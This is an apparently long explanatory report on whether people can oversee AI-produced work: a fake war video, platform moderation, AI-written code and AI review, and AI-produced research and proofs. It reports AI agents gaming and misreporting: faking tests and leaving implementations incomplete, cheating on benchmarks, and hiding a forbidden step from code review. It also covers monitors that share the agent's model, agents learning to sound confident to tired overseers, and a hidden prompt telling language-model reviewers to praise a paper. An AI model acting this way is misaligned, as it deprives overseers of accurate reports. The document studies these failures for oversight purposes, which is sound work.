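### The fabricated video of Haifa

On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted a video of ruined buildings under the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The scene was fake, and the video received more than 700,000 views. The Oversight Board ruled on Meta's handling of it in March 2026, in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*.

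A reviewer who looked closely could have found reasons to doubt the video. Unrealistic white birds flew through the picture, the caption mixed headlines with unrelated hashtags, and several commenters said AI had made the video. These signs didn't prove it was fake, since a careless page can also post real footage with a muddled caption.

A reviewer could not have found the better evidence in the video itself. The news agency AFP had already identified a very similar video from TikTok as AI-generated. The people behind the page were also suspect, but Meta investigated them only after the Board asked about them. It then disabled three administrators' accounts, one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one because Meta had already disabled another account with the same owner, and one for artificially inflating engagement.

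Fact-checkers used similar outside evidence on other fakes from the same war. Factly's *AI-generated videos are being shared as real visuals* (2025) traced a clip of Haifa in flames to a TikTok post where it was described as AI-generated. Full Fact found that a video said to show ruins in Tel Aviv had appeared on 28 May, before the strikes began. In AAP's *Social media bombarded by fake AI videos of Israel-Iran conflict*, an expert compared a fake video of a strike on a building with real drone footage, which showed little damage to the roof.

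According to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), the video in the Board's case lasted 23 seconds. At the pace Willner describes, a reviewer who watched it once would have had 6 to 20 seconds left to decide.

These cases don't really test Cunningham's prediction, because the fakers were not very determined. One of them had labelled his work as AI-generated, and a commercial detector gave Factly's Haifa clip a score of 97.2%. But better detectors would solve only part of the problem, because whether footage is genuine and whether the claim it illustrates is true are separate external questions. Euronews describes a video game clip that was presented as a battle between an Iranian plane and a US ship. It passed 7 million views on X, and the governor of Texas shared it and then deleted it. Israel's foreign minister, by contrast, shared a video of an attack on Tehran's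 Evin Prison that was probably AI-generated, although the attack did take place.

No reviewer at Meta judged the Haifa video before the Board took up the case. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but Meta's software didn't prioritise it for human review. A classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they never got to it because Meta sends them more than they can handle. The user who appealed to the Board complained about "terrorism acts" and gave no clear sign of knowing the video was fake. This user could bring the post to a reviewer's attention but, unlike the Czech photographer, could not point out what was wrong with it.

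The Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the post could stay up because it was unlikely to cause imminent physical harm. But it decided that Meta should have given the post a "High Risk AI" label. Only Meta's in-house policy staff could apply that label. Meta's automatic labels worked only for still images, so it relied on people who uploaded videos to disclose that they had used AI.

Most of the Board's seven recommendations would give outside facts to the people who need them. The Board asked Meta to attach records of origin and invisible watermarks to the output of its own AI tools, show users such records wherever they exist, invest in better detection, and use its high-risk labels far more often. It also wanted Meta to look for dangerous falsehoods during a crisis instead of waiting for partners to report them. In the other two, it called for separate rules for AI-generated content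 and a clear explanation of the penalties for not disclosing such content.

Records of origin can confirm that material is genuine, but they are less useful for identifying fakes because some AI tools don't attach them and users can easily remove them. AAP found people sharing a fake video with the AI company's visible watermark cropped out.

Meta replied in May 2026. According to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, by the Board's co-chair, Mansour, Meta declined to write separate rules, described three recommendations as partly implemented, and said it was still assessing two. It said its existing procedures covered the recommendation about crises.

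### Which judgements Bluesky leaves to people

Bluesky's public record of its labels gives some idea of how a platform divides these judgements between software and people. The table shows the median delay between a post and its label, and the share of labelled posts that researchers in the Bluesky study also found unsafe.

| Label | Median delay | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic media | 4.9 seconds | 80.2% |
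| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Sexual | 6.2 seconds | 85.6% |
| Nudity | 8.1 seconds | 93.7% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 91.9% |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 50.9% |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 89.2% |
| Sexual art | 10.8 days | 95.5% |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 66.7% |

The fast labels mostly concern what an image shows, and the two most disputed labels are both slow. But delay is a weak measure of how much human judgement went into a label. It includes the time before anyone reports a post and the time the report waits in a queue, so a label that arrives after thirteen days may reflect half a minute's thought. Bluesky (2026) says it began 2025 with significant review backlogs, which would lengthen the delays even if people made decisions in the same way.

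Bluesky says that people apply the rude, intolerant and threat labels, which supports the main division. Its figures also show that delay is an imperfect proxy for whether a person applied a label. People applied 18% of the nudity labels, even though the median delay was eight seconds. Bluesky reported no manual labels for sexual art in 2025, although the median delay was almost eleven days. The researchers think many of the sexual art labels came from appeals by artists who said software had mistaken their drawings for porn.

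When a platform leaves a judgement to people, it can also go unmade. Bluesky had labelled only 6 of the 27 posts that the researchers found unsafe among the 1,000 random posts, all with the kinds of label that software applies. It had labelled none of the 17 unsafe posts in the categories it leaves to people. Seventeen posts are too few for a reliable rate, but the result makes sense because moderators mostly see what users report.

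Software has also begun to moderate some of this contested content. In October 2025 Bluesky started to detect toxic replies automatically and make them less visible, and it says daily reports of antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79%. The fall could mean that the software identifies toxic replies accurately, or only that fewer people saw the replies it flagged.

### A scale of judgeability

To judge a post, a reviewer may need only the post itself, the post and its context, or evidence from elsewhere. What a reviewer needs to judge AI-produced work varies in the same three ways.

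| Grade | Moderation | AI-produced work |
|---|---|---|
| Judgeable on sight | Nudity; copies of known illegal images | A program that won't start |
| Judgeable with context | Hate speech; coded messages | Whether a code change does what the team wanted |
| Judgeable only by investigation | Whether a video is genuine or a claim is true | Whether a program is secure or a research result is sound |

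Automated moderation has performed best on items in the first grade, whereas much of the AI work people rely on falls in the second and third. So the critics are right that most AI work is harder to judge than most posts. But moderation also has hard cases, and the Haifa video shows that human review of them can fail because nobody has time to investigate.

Some AI-produced work is slow to judge even though everything needed to judge it is on the page, which is rare in moderation. The validity of a mathematical proof, for example, is an internal property, but an expert may need days to check it. Cunningham's optimism about internal properties depends on people being able to label many examples quickly, so it doesn't extend to such work. On the other hand, someone investigating a program can usually run it and inspect every line, while a moderator in an office can't go to Haifa to see which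 buildings are standing.

His argument about fakers may apply better to AI work. Training an AI system until its work passes a quick check is similar to altering a video until it passes a detector, even if nobody intends to deceive. The faults that remain will tend to be those the check can't find.

The length of an item is a poor guide to its grade. A reviewer can recognise a two-hour pornographic film within seconds, while a 23-second video of ruined buildings may require searching other footage and the account's history. Similarly, an engineer may have to understand a large program to judge a change to one line of it. A proof thousands of lines long can need much less human effort if its author wrote it in a language a computer can check, although a person still has to confirm that it proves the intended theorem.

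## AI-written code: what happens to review when output grows

Code is the AI-produced work that most resembles social media posts in volume, but a code change normally goes through several checks that posts don't. A programmer, or an AI agent working for one, makes the change in a separate copy of the program and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the main version. Software compiles the new code if necessary and runs the project's tests, each of which gives the program some input and compares the result with the expected one. A colleague then reads the changed lines and either approves them or asks for corrections. After merging and releasing the change, the team watches for crashes and slowdowns, and can restore the earlier code if the change causes trouble.

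*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviewers' useful comments cover alternative designs and how easy the code will be to maintain, as well as bugs. Projects with more participation in review tend to have fewer defects after release, though this may be because well-run projects do better at both. A smaller proportion of the comments on larger changes are useful, which is a concern if AI makes changes larger as well as more numerous.

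### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its results are probably better than average.

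| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Commented on by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI does not explain all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was that AI increased output by 46%. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

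The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. If the shares in the table start from the same months as these totals, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The share of pull requests that people reviewed therefore fell, even though they reviewed more of them. At TikTok, by contrast, the number of removals involving a person fell by more than half.

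The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. A silent approval isn't proof of neglect, because the reviewer may have read the change carefully and found it good. But the changes had also become larger, and reviewers with twice the load probably weren't reading each one as closely.

Changes that people did comment on were slow to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all merged changes, delays peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, mostly because more changes merged without human comments. Late in the study, the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Like Meta with its product risk reviews, it still required approval but let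 software approve some changes.

Hiring more reviewers would have helped only temporarily. *Flow-by-Flow* models the amount of material to review as growing at a constant percentage rate and shows that a one-off increase in capacity then delays a review shortfall by only a fixed amount of time. If this company's volume kept growing at the same rate, doubling its review capacity would delay the shortfall by about eight months.

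Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The volume of AI-written code seems to have reduced the attention available for reviewing all code.

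### What a steady revert rate can show

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points, raising the share of pull requests left unmerged from 9% to 15%. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality, because bad code is easier to merge when a company reviews less strictly.

Reverts are more informative, since they happen after the code has had a chance to fail. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the company had started to merge a lot of obviously broken code, both measures should have got worse. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim.

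A revert rate has much the same weakness as YouTube's reinstatement rate, because it includes only mistakes that someone noticed and decided to undo. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious fault and the team notices and reverts half of them. The revert rate is 2%. If the share of faulty changes rises to 6% but the team notices and reverts only a third of them, the revert rate is still 2%, while the share of changes that leave a serious fault in the program has doubled from 2% to 4%. A team that reads less of its own code might well become slower to notice faults.

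Teams can also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He et al. estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. The increase would be a good sign if AI helped developers clear a backlog of old bugs.

### Changes merged without human review

Bodkin and colleagues' study of open-source AI projects provides some of the best evidence from outside this company. Merged pull requests with signs of AI use had a review rate about eight percentage points lower than the rest, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor instead of counting every pull request equally. This fits the finding that reviewers did not treat AI-written code differently.

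Human review was least common for accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these pull requests, down from about half in early 2024. Some of the decline is due to changes in which projects were active, since the rate was about 40% among projects active throughout the study. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume, not by AI use, so AI may not have written all of this code.

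The AI companies do not publish comparable figures, but some of their staff have described how they work. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This shows that at least one person at a leading laboratory relies on code he rarely reads, but one researcher's habits can't establish a company's review rate.

Complete delegation still seems to be a minority practice among developers more generally. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which, depending on the kind of use, 39% to 46% of respondents had AI draft review comments that a person then checked or edited. Between 13% and 23% let AI write comments autonomously. The survey provides no evidence that AI review had solved the problem of volume. Interviews suggested that a growing number of pull requests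 leads people to adopt AI review.

### The Bun port: tests in place of reading

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, was an extreme case. In July 2026, the port moved 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

At 200 to 400 lines an hour, a careful reader would need roughly 1,300 to 2,700 hours to read that much code. In 11 eight-hour days, one person could read between 3% and 7% of it. Comparing each passage with its translation would take longer still. The test suite therefore had to do most of the checking.

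Tests are unusually well suited to checking a port because the old program already defines the correct behaviour. If the old and new versions give different results on a test, something has probably gone wrong. The tests also hold reference judgements that people can reuse with almost no effort, like the hashes platforms use to recognise known illegal images. But a hash can only find copies, while a test can check code that nobody has seen before.

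However, passing a test shows only that the program behaved correctly in the case tested. The new version may fail on an input that nobody thought to include, or only when two operations happen in an unusual order. It may use slightly more memory every hour and crash after a week. An attacker will look for the inputs that the tests leave out. If a test expects the wrong answer, a faithful translation will reproduce the mistake. Tests also don't show whether people will understand the new code when they next need to change it.

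The team also has to check that the AI hasn't changed the tests or written code that merely passes them. Bodkin and colleagues list faked tests and incomplete implementations among the known ways AI systems get credit for work they haven't done. Checking that the tests are intact is much quicker than reading half a million lines, so it is a sensible use of a supervising engineer's time.

Tests are weaker evidence for a new feature, because there is no old program to compare it with. Suppose a manager asks for a discount for customers who have spent more than £100, and means £100 this year. If an AI takes this to mean £100 ever, it may write both the code and the tests on that assumption, and every test will then pass. Someone who knows what the manager wanted has to write or check the tests.

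### What an audit of code would cost

TikTok could measure the precision of its removals by having people check 10,000 of them. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 83 hours, or two weeks' work for one person. Checking 10,000 code changes at an hour each would take 10,000 hours, or five or six years' work.

Most companies would not have enough code changes for an audit of 10,000. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so an audit of that size would cover more than a month's output. Sampling saves so much work in moderation partly because platforms make tens of millions of decisions, and it would save a software company less because its output is much smaller.

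A smaller audit would still be useful. If 5% of changes contain a serious fault, a random sample of 400 would narrow the rate to between about 3% and 7%, by the same formula as for TikTok's removals. Checking the sample would take 400 hours a month, or two to three full-time engineers. A company with several hundred developers could spare them, and it would learn if the rate of serious faults doubled.

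The larger problem, as with TikTok's removals, is that the auditors may not recognise the faults. The company could estimate how many they miss by planting known faults in the sample. If the auditors find 20 of 40 planted faults, the company can estimate the total number of real faults in the sample by roughly doubling the number they report. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, in which case this estimate would be too low.

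Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing people's understanding instead. In a "comprehension audit", independent experts choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without AI's help. If those people would fail on a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. No laboratory has tried this yet, and people can understand a program well and still miss a bug in it. But an audit could reveal, before a system fails, that nobody understands it.

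Code is easier to oversee than posts in some ways and harder in others. Compilers and test suites catch some errors in code automatically, but they can't judge a hateful post or a war video. Engineers can also release a change to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* limits its warning about overwhelmed reviewers to work that no mechanical check can prove correct, so the warning applies only partly to well-tested code.

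On the other hand, moderators can usually judge a post on its own, whereas two code changes can each be correct and still fail together. A fault may also have no effect until a rare event triggers it months later. By then other code may depend on the faulty change, and reverting it could break more than it fixes. Reverting it also can't recover customer data that someone has already stolen.

### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

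Companies have too few people to read the code, so they have turned to AI reviewers, and there are now reasonable measurements of what these can find. Yang and colleagues built a test from 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half, which were found later. The AI reviewers received the proposed change and a copy of the project from before the bug was known, without being told that there was a bug to find.

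The best AI reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, identified the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had scored 47.7%, so the rate rose by 24 percentage points in about five months.

AI reviewers' performance fell by as much as 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private code collections at one company. A reviewer could see only 23% of the bugs in those changes from the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaved when it ran. AI reviewers also did worse on larger changes, and AI-assisted changes have been getting larger.

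These rates measure recall only for bugs that people eventually found, since the test can't include bugs nobody has noticed. They also don't measure false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models tend to find faults in correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. If developers have to investigate many false alarms, AI review will use up some of the attention it was meant to save.

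Yang and colleagues also estimate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, while people alone catch 50%. Neither figure comes from watching people review code with an AI. The 50% follows from how they built the test. The 82.1% is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that the AI found:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821

The sum is right only if people catch just as many bugs when they work with an AI. They might catch fewer if they relied on it. One controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite found that AI-generated reviews helped expert developers find more minor issues, but did not increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time. The tools may have improved since, but the result is a reason to test people and AI together.

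### Whether related models miss the same bugs

Moderation software mostly judges posts written by people, whereas an AI code reviewer increasingly judges code written by another AI, sometimes the same model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this undermines the check, because models from the same family are trained similarly and so tend to miss the same errors. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself.

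The size of the problem depends on how much the reviewers' misses overlap. Suppose two reviewers each miss 28% of bugs, about the rate for the best reviewer above. If their misses are independent, about 8% of bugs will get past both. If they always miss the same bugs, 28% will still get through.

Review agents seem to miss many of the same problems. Yang and colleagues found that using several agents improved detection by only 4.7%, at more than five times the cost. If the agents' misses had been independent, the gain should have been much larger, unless the system lost many correct findings when it combined the reviews.

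But overlap doesn't prove that the models share a blind spot, since some bugs are hard for everyone. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed. People and language models seem to struggle with some of the same bugs, despite how different they are.

Different models also make different mistakes. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyses 86,726 errors in code from seven language models and finds that the patterns differ substantially between them. But it covers only code that failed to compile or crashed, and a reviewer most needs to catch code that runs and gives the wrong answer. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a comparison in which older models made similar kinds of mistake overall, but sometimes completely different ones on the same task. A reviewer from a different model family could therefore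 help even if its overall error rate were no lower.

It is difficult to measure how much a model's blind spots weaken its review of its own work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6's reviews of its own work, done both in the same session and in a new one, with reviews by other companies' models. If another company's model does better, it may have different blind spots or just be a better reviewer. The paper acknowledges that its design can't separate the two explanations.

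The code changes that Yang and colleagues used to measure catch rates date from 2015 to 2026, so people presumably wrote much of the code. If AI reviewers are worse at finding faults in the work of their own model family, the 71.9% catch rate is too optimistic for a company where AI both writes and reviews the code.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

After the lockdown, YouTube could bring back reviewers who still knew how to do the job. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt that the people who supervise AI agents will keep the skills they need. Overseers who mostly approve an AI's actions get little practice at doing the work, grow tired of approving, and lose track of what the system is doing. Experienced developers start to take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. This leaves overseers poorly prepared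 to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to sound confident. Overseers would then find mistakes even harder to notice.

This position paper includes no experiment of its own, and much of the evidence it cites is indirect. A study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies is observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but that doesn't show they had permanently lost any skill. Other evidence comes from developers' own accounts of boredom and distraction. Developers can accurately report being bored, but they may be poor judges of whether they are missing more bugs.

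There is some stronger evidence on learning. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers used an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. This suggests that AI could limit the supply of new reviewers, but it doesn't show that experienced reviewers will get worse at reviewing.

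The opposing view is that AI tools make reviewers better. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 79% of respondents used AI to understand a change or guide their review, which could help them follow code they would otherwise have skimmed. Yang and colleagues found that AI was better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems, while people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain. Reviewers who can leave some of the bug-hunting to AI have more time to consider the design.

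Overseers may also improve with practice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about how agents fail. Participants who had already met a kind of failure rated it easier to notice than those who hadn't did. But they also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. The study collected opinions and didn't test whether participants noticed failures, so it gives only weak support to either side.

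Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are part of the answer, but think overseers also need rest, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They recommend planting known errors in an AI's work to see whether its overseers catch them. A company could also use this method to test their claim, by planting similar faults in its review queue before it adopts AI agents and again a year later, and comparing how many the same reviewers find.

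## AI-produced research: judging results that take experts days or longer

A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, but few research results allow such a direct test. An experiment can run without errors and still fail to support its conclusion. The difficulty of judging AI-produced research therefore depends on which checks are available. Open-ended studies need an expert's judgement, attempts to improve an AI model can target a benchmark score, and software can verify a mathematical proof if somebody has written it in a form the software can read.

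### Open-ended studies

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do research that no score can measure. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was whether researchers could split a language model's personality into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

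An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credit and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did nearly all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent working on the alarm tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The alarm the agent proposed instead was close to methods other researchers had already published. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

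The agent working on personality chose five traits without a principled reason. It also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait partly by counting words typical of it, which could make the agent's control over the trait look better than it was.

A non-expert would have noticed that both papers were hard to read and exceeded the conference's page limit, and a careful one could have spotted the leap from a few failures to a claim of impossibility. But only someone who knew the field would have recognised the alarm as a near copy of earlier work. Nguyen also knew from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, so he could tell that its observations were probably right even though its conclusion was not.

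AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms, and the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. But one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't distinguish an AI reviewer that recognises bad work from one that rejects everything.

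Each human review took days, which is why the study covers only two papers. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results, but newer models might do better. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how much expert time it takes to judge open-ended research than about what agents will be able to do.

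### How much peer review catches

Few papers get a review from someone who has spent months on the same question. Scientists mostly rely on peer review, in which a few other researchers read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Kirgis and colleagues say this system was overstretched before AI began to write papers. Submissions to AI conferences have grown so fast that organisers use software to match papers with reviewers, and those reviewers are often not experts on the subject. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line.

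In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. These figures fit together if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that did so at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so an actual agreement of 75% gives a Cohen's kappa of

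(0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.33

The two researchers who judged Bluesky posts reached 0.80. The comparison is a little unfair to the committees, because many of the posts were easy to judge and a committee has to choose among sound papers as well as reject unsound ones. Still, the comparison suggests that a single acceptance is weak evidence of quality.

Acceptance of a paper is even weaker evidence if a developer can generate papers with little effort. Suppose a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance. A developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and doesn't have to mention the other papers.

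Peer review also misses errors that anyone could find. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an analysis by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 cited a work that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The sharpest rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. A false reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up, though it doesn't make the paper's result wrong.

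Topaz's team used AI to separate invented references from badly formatted ones, so AI can help with this kind of checking. But when reviewers hand the whole job to a language model, hidden text in a paper can manipulate the review. Retraction Watch reports that Nick Brown, who looks for problems in published research, found an instruction in tiny type, hidden in a figure, for language models to review the paper favourably. A biomechanics journal published at least one paper with a hidden prompt, which the publisher later retracted.

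### Research scored by a benchmark

A fixed score avoids much of this disagreement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, in which a model obeys a disguised harmful request
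- prompt injection, in which it follows instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of the goal instead of pursuing the goal
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and used the result to choose the next method. A separate program tested each trained model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each:

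(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before training, and 1 is a perfect score. The program combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't make up for failing one benchmark by excelling at the others. For fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is 0. The program also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

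The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would probably be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

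Besides reading the scores, people had to choose the failures and the benchmarks, keep one benchmark hidden, and decide what would count as cheating. Chen and colleagues excluded about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) because agents had cheated. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from code review.

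That review was automated. The agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training. Claude Opus 4.8 monitors then compared the paper with the code. The monitors and agents were the same model, so they may share blind spots, as AI code reviewers can. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that Chen and colleagues detected.

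They claim success only for failures that benchmarks can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concerns the rest of alignment research, where important tasks are vague and hard to supervise. It argues that automated research could look convincing and still contain a critical error that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive. Researchers would then be wrongly confident that a new system was safe.

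### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics has a stricter check than any benchmark. An author can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts the proof, and the author hasn't added assumptions or used the keyword that leaves a step unproved, the theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics. A computer can finish this check in hours, while experts might need months to check the proof themselves.

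This guarantee covers only the formal statement. Suppose somebody wants to prove the famous conjecture, still open, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, but mistakenly writes "at most 2" and forgets to require that the primes be different. The statement is now trivially true, because every prime differs from itself by 0. Lean will accept a proof of it, but that proof won't help solve the open problem.

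Such mistakes are fairly common even among specialists. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, and people confirmed and fixed them. Contributors to FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 statements, had made 511 such corrections by October 2026, though some statements may have needed more than one.

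Language models also make these mistakes. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a way to catch some of them. If a problem has one correct answer, but Lean accepts both a proof that the answer is 3 and a proof that it is 5, the formal version must be wrong. This test flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. The true error rate is probably higher, since a mistranslated problem can still have only one provable answer.

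A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to verify. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They also gave it a false proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the chatbot to translate the argument into Lean, it silently corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have thought the written argument was sound.

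The same paper reports discrepancies in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find its solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. One bound claimed in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues found another bound whose statement and argument both differ between the written proof and the Lean version.

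They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the written proof still have to check it themselves.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, but their proof doesn't rule out an algorithm that is nearly always right on the papers mathematicians write.

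### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors, as reported in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

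OpenAI had reason to be careful. In February it had published attempts at ten research-level problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described correctness as "hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts judged at least five of the proofs likely to be correct, but that one OpenAI had been confident in turned out to be wrong.

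The October warning proved justified within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found it in an internal audit.

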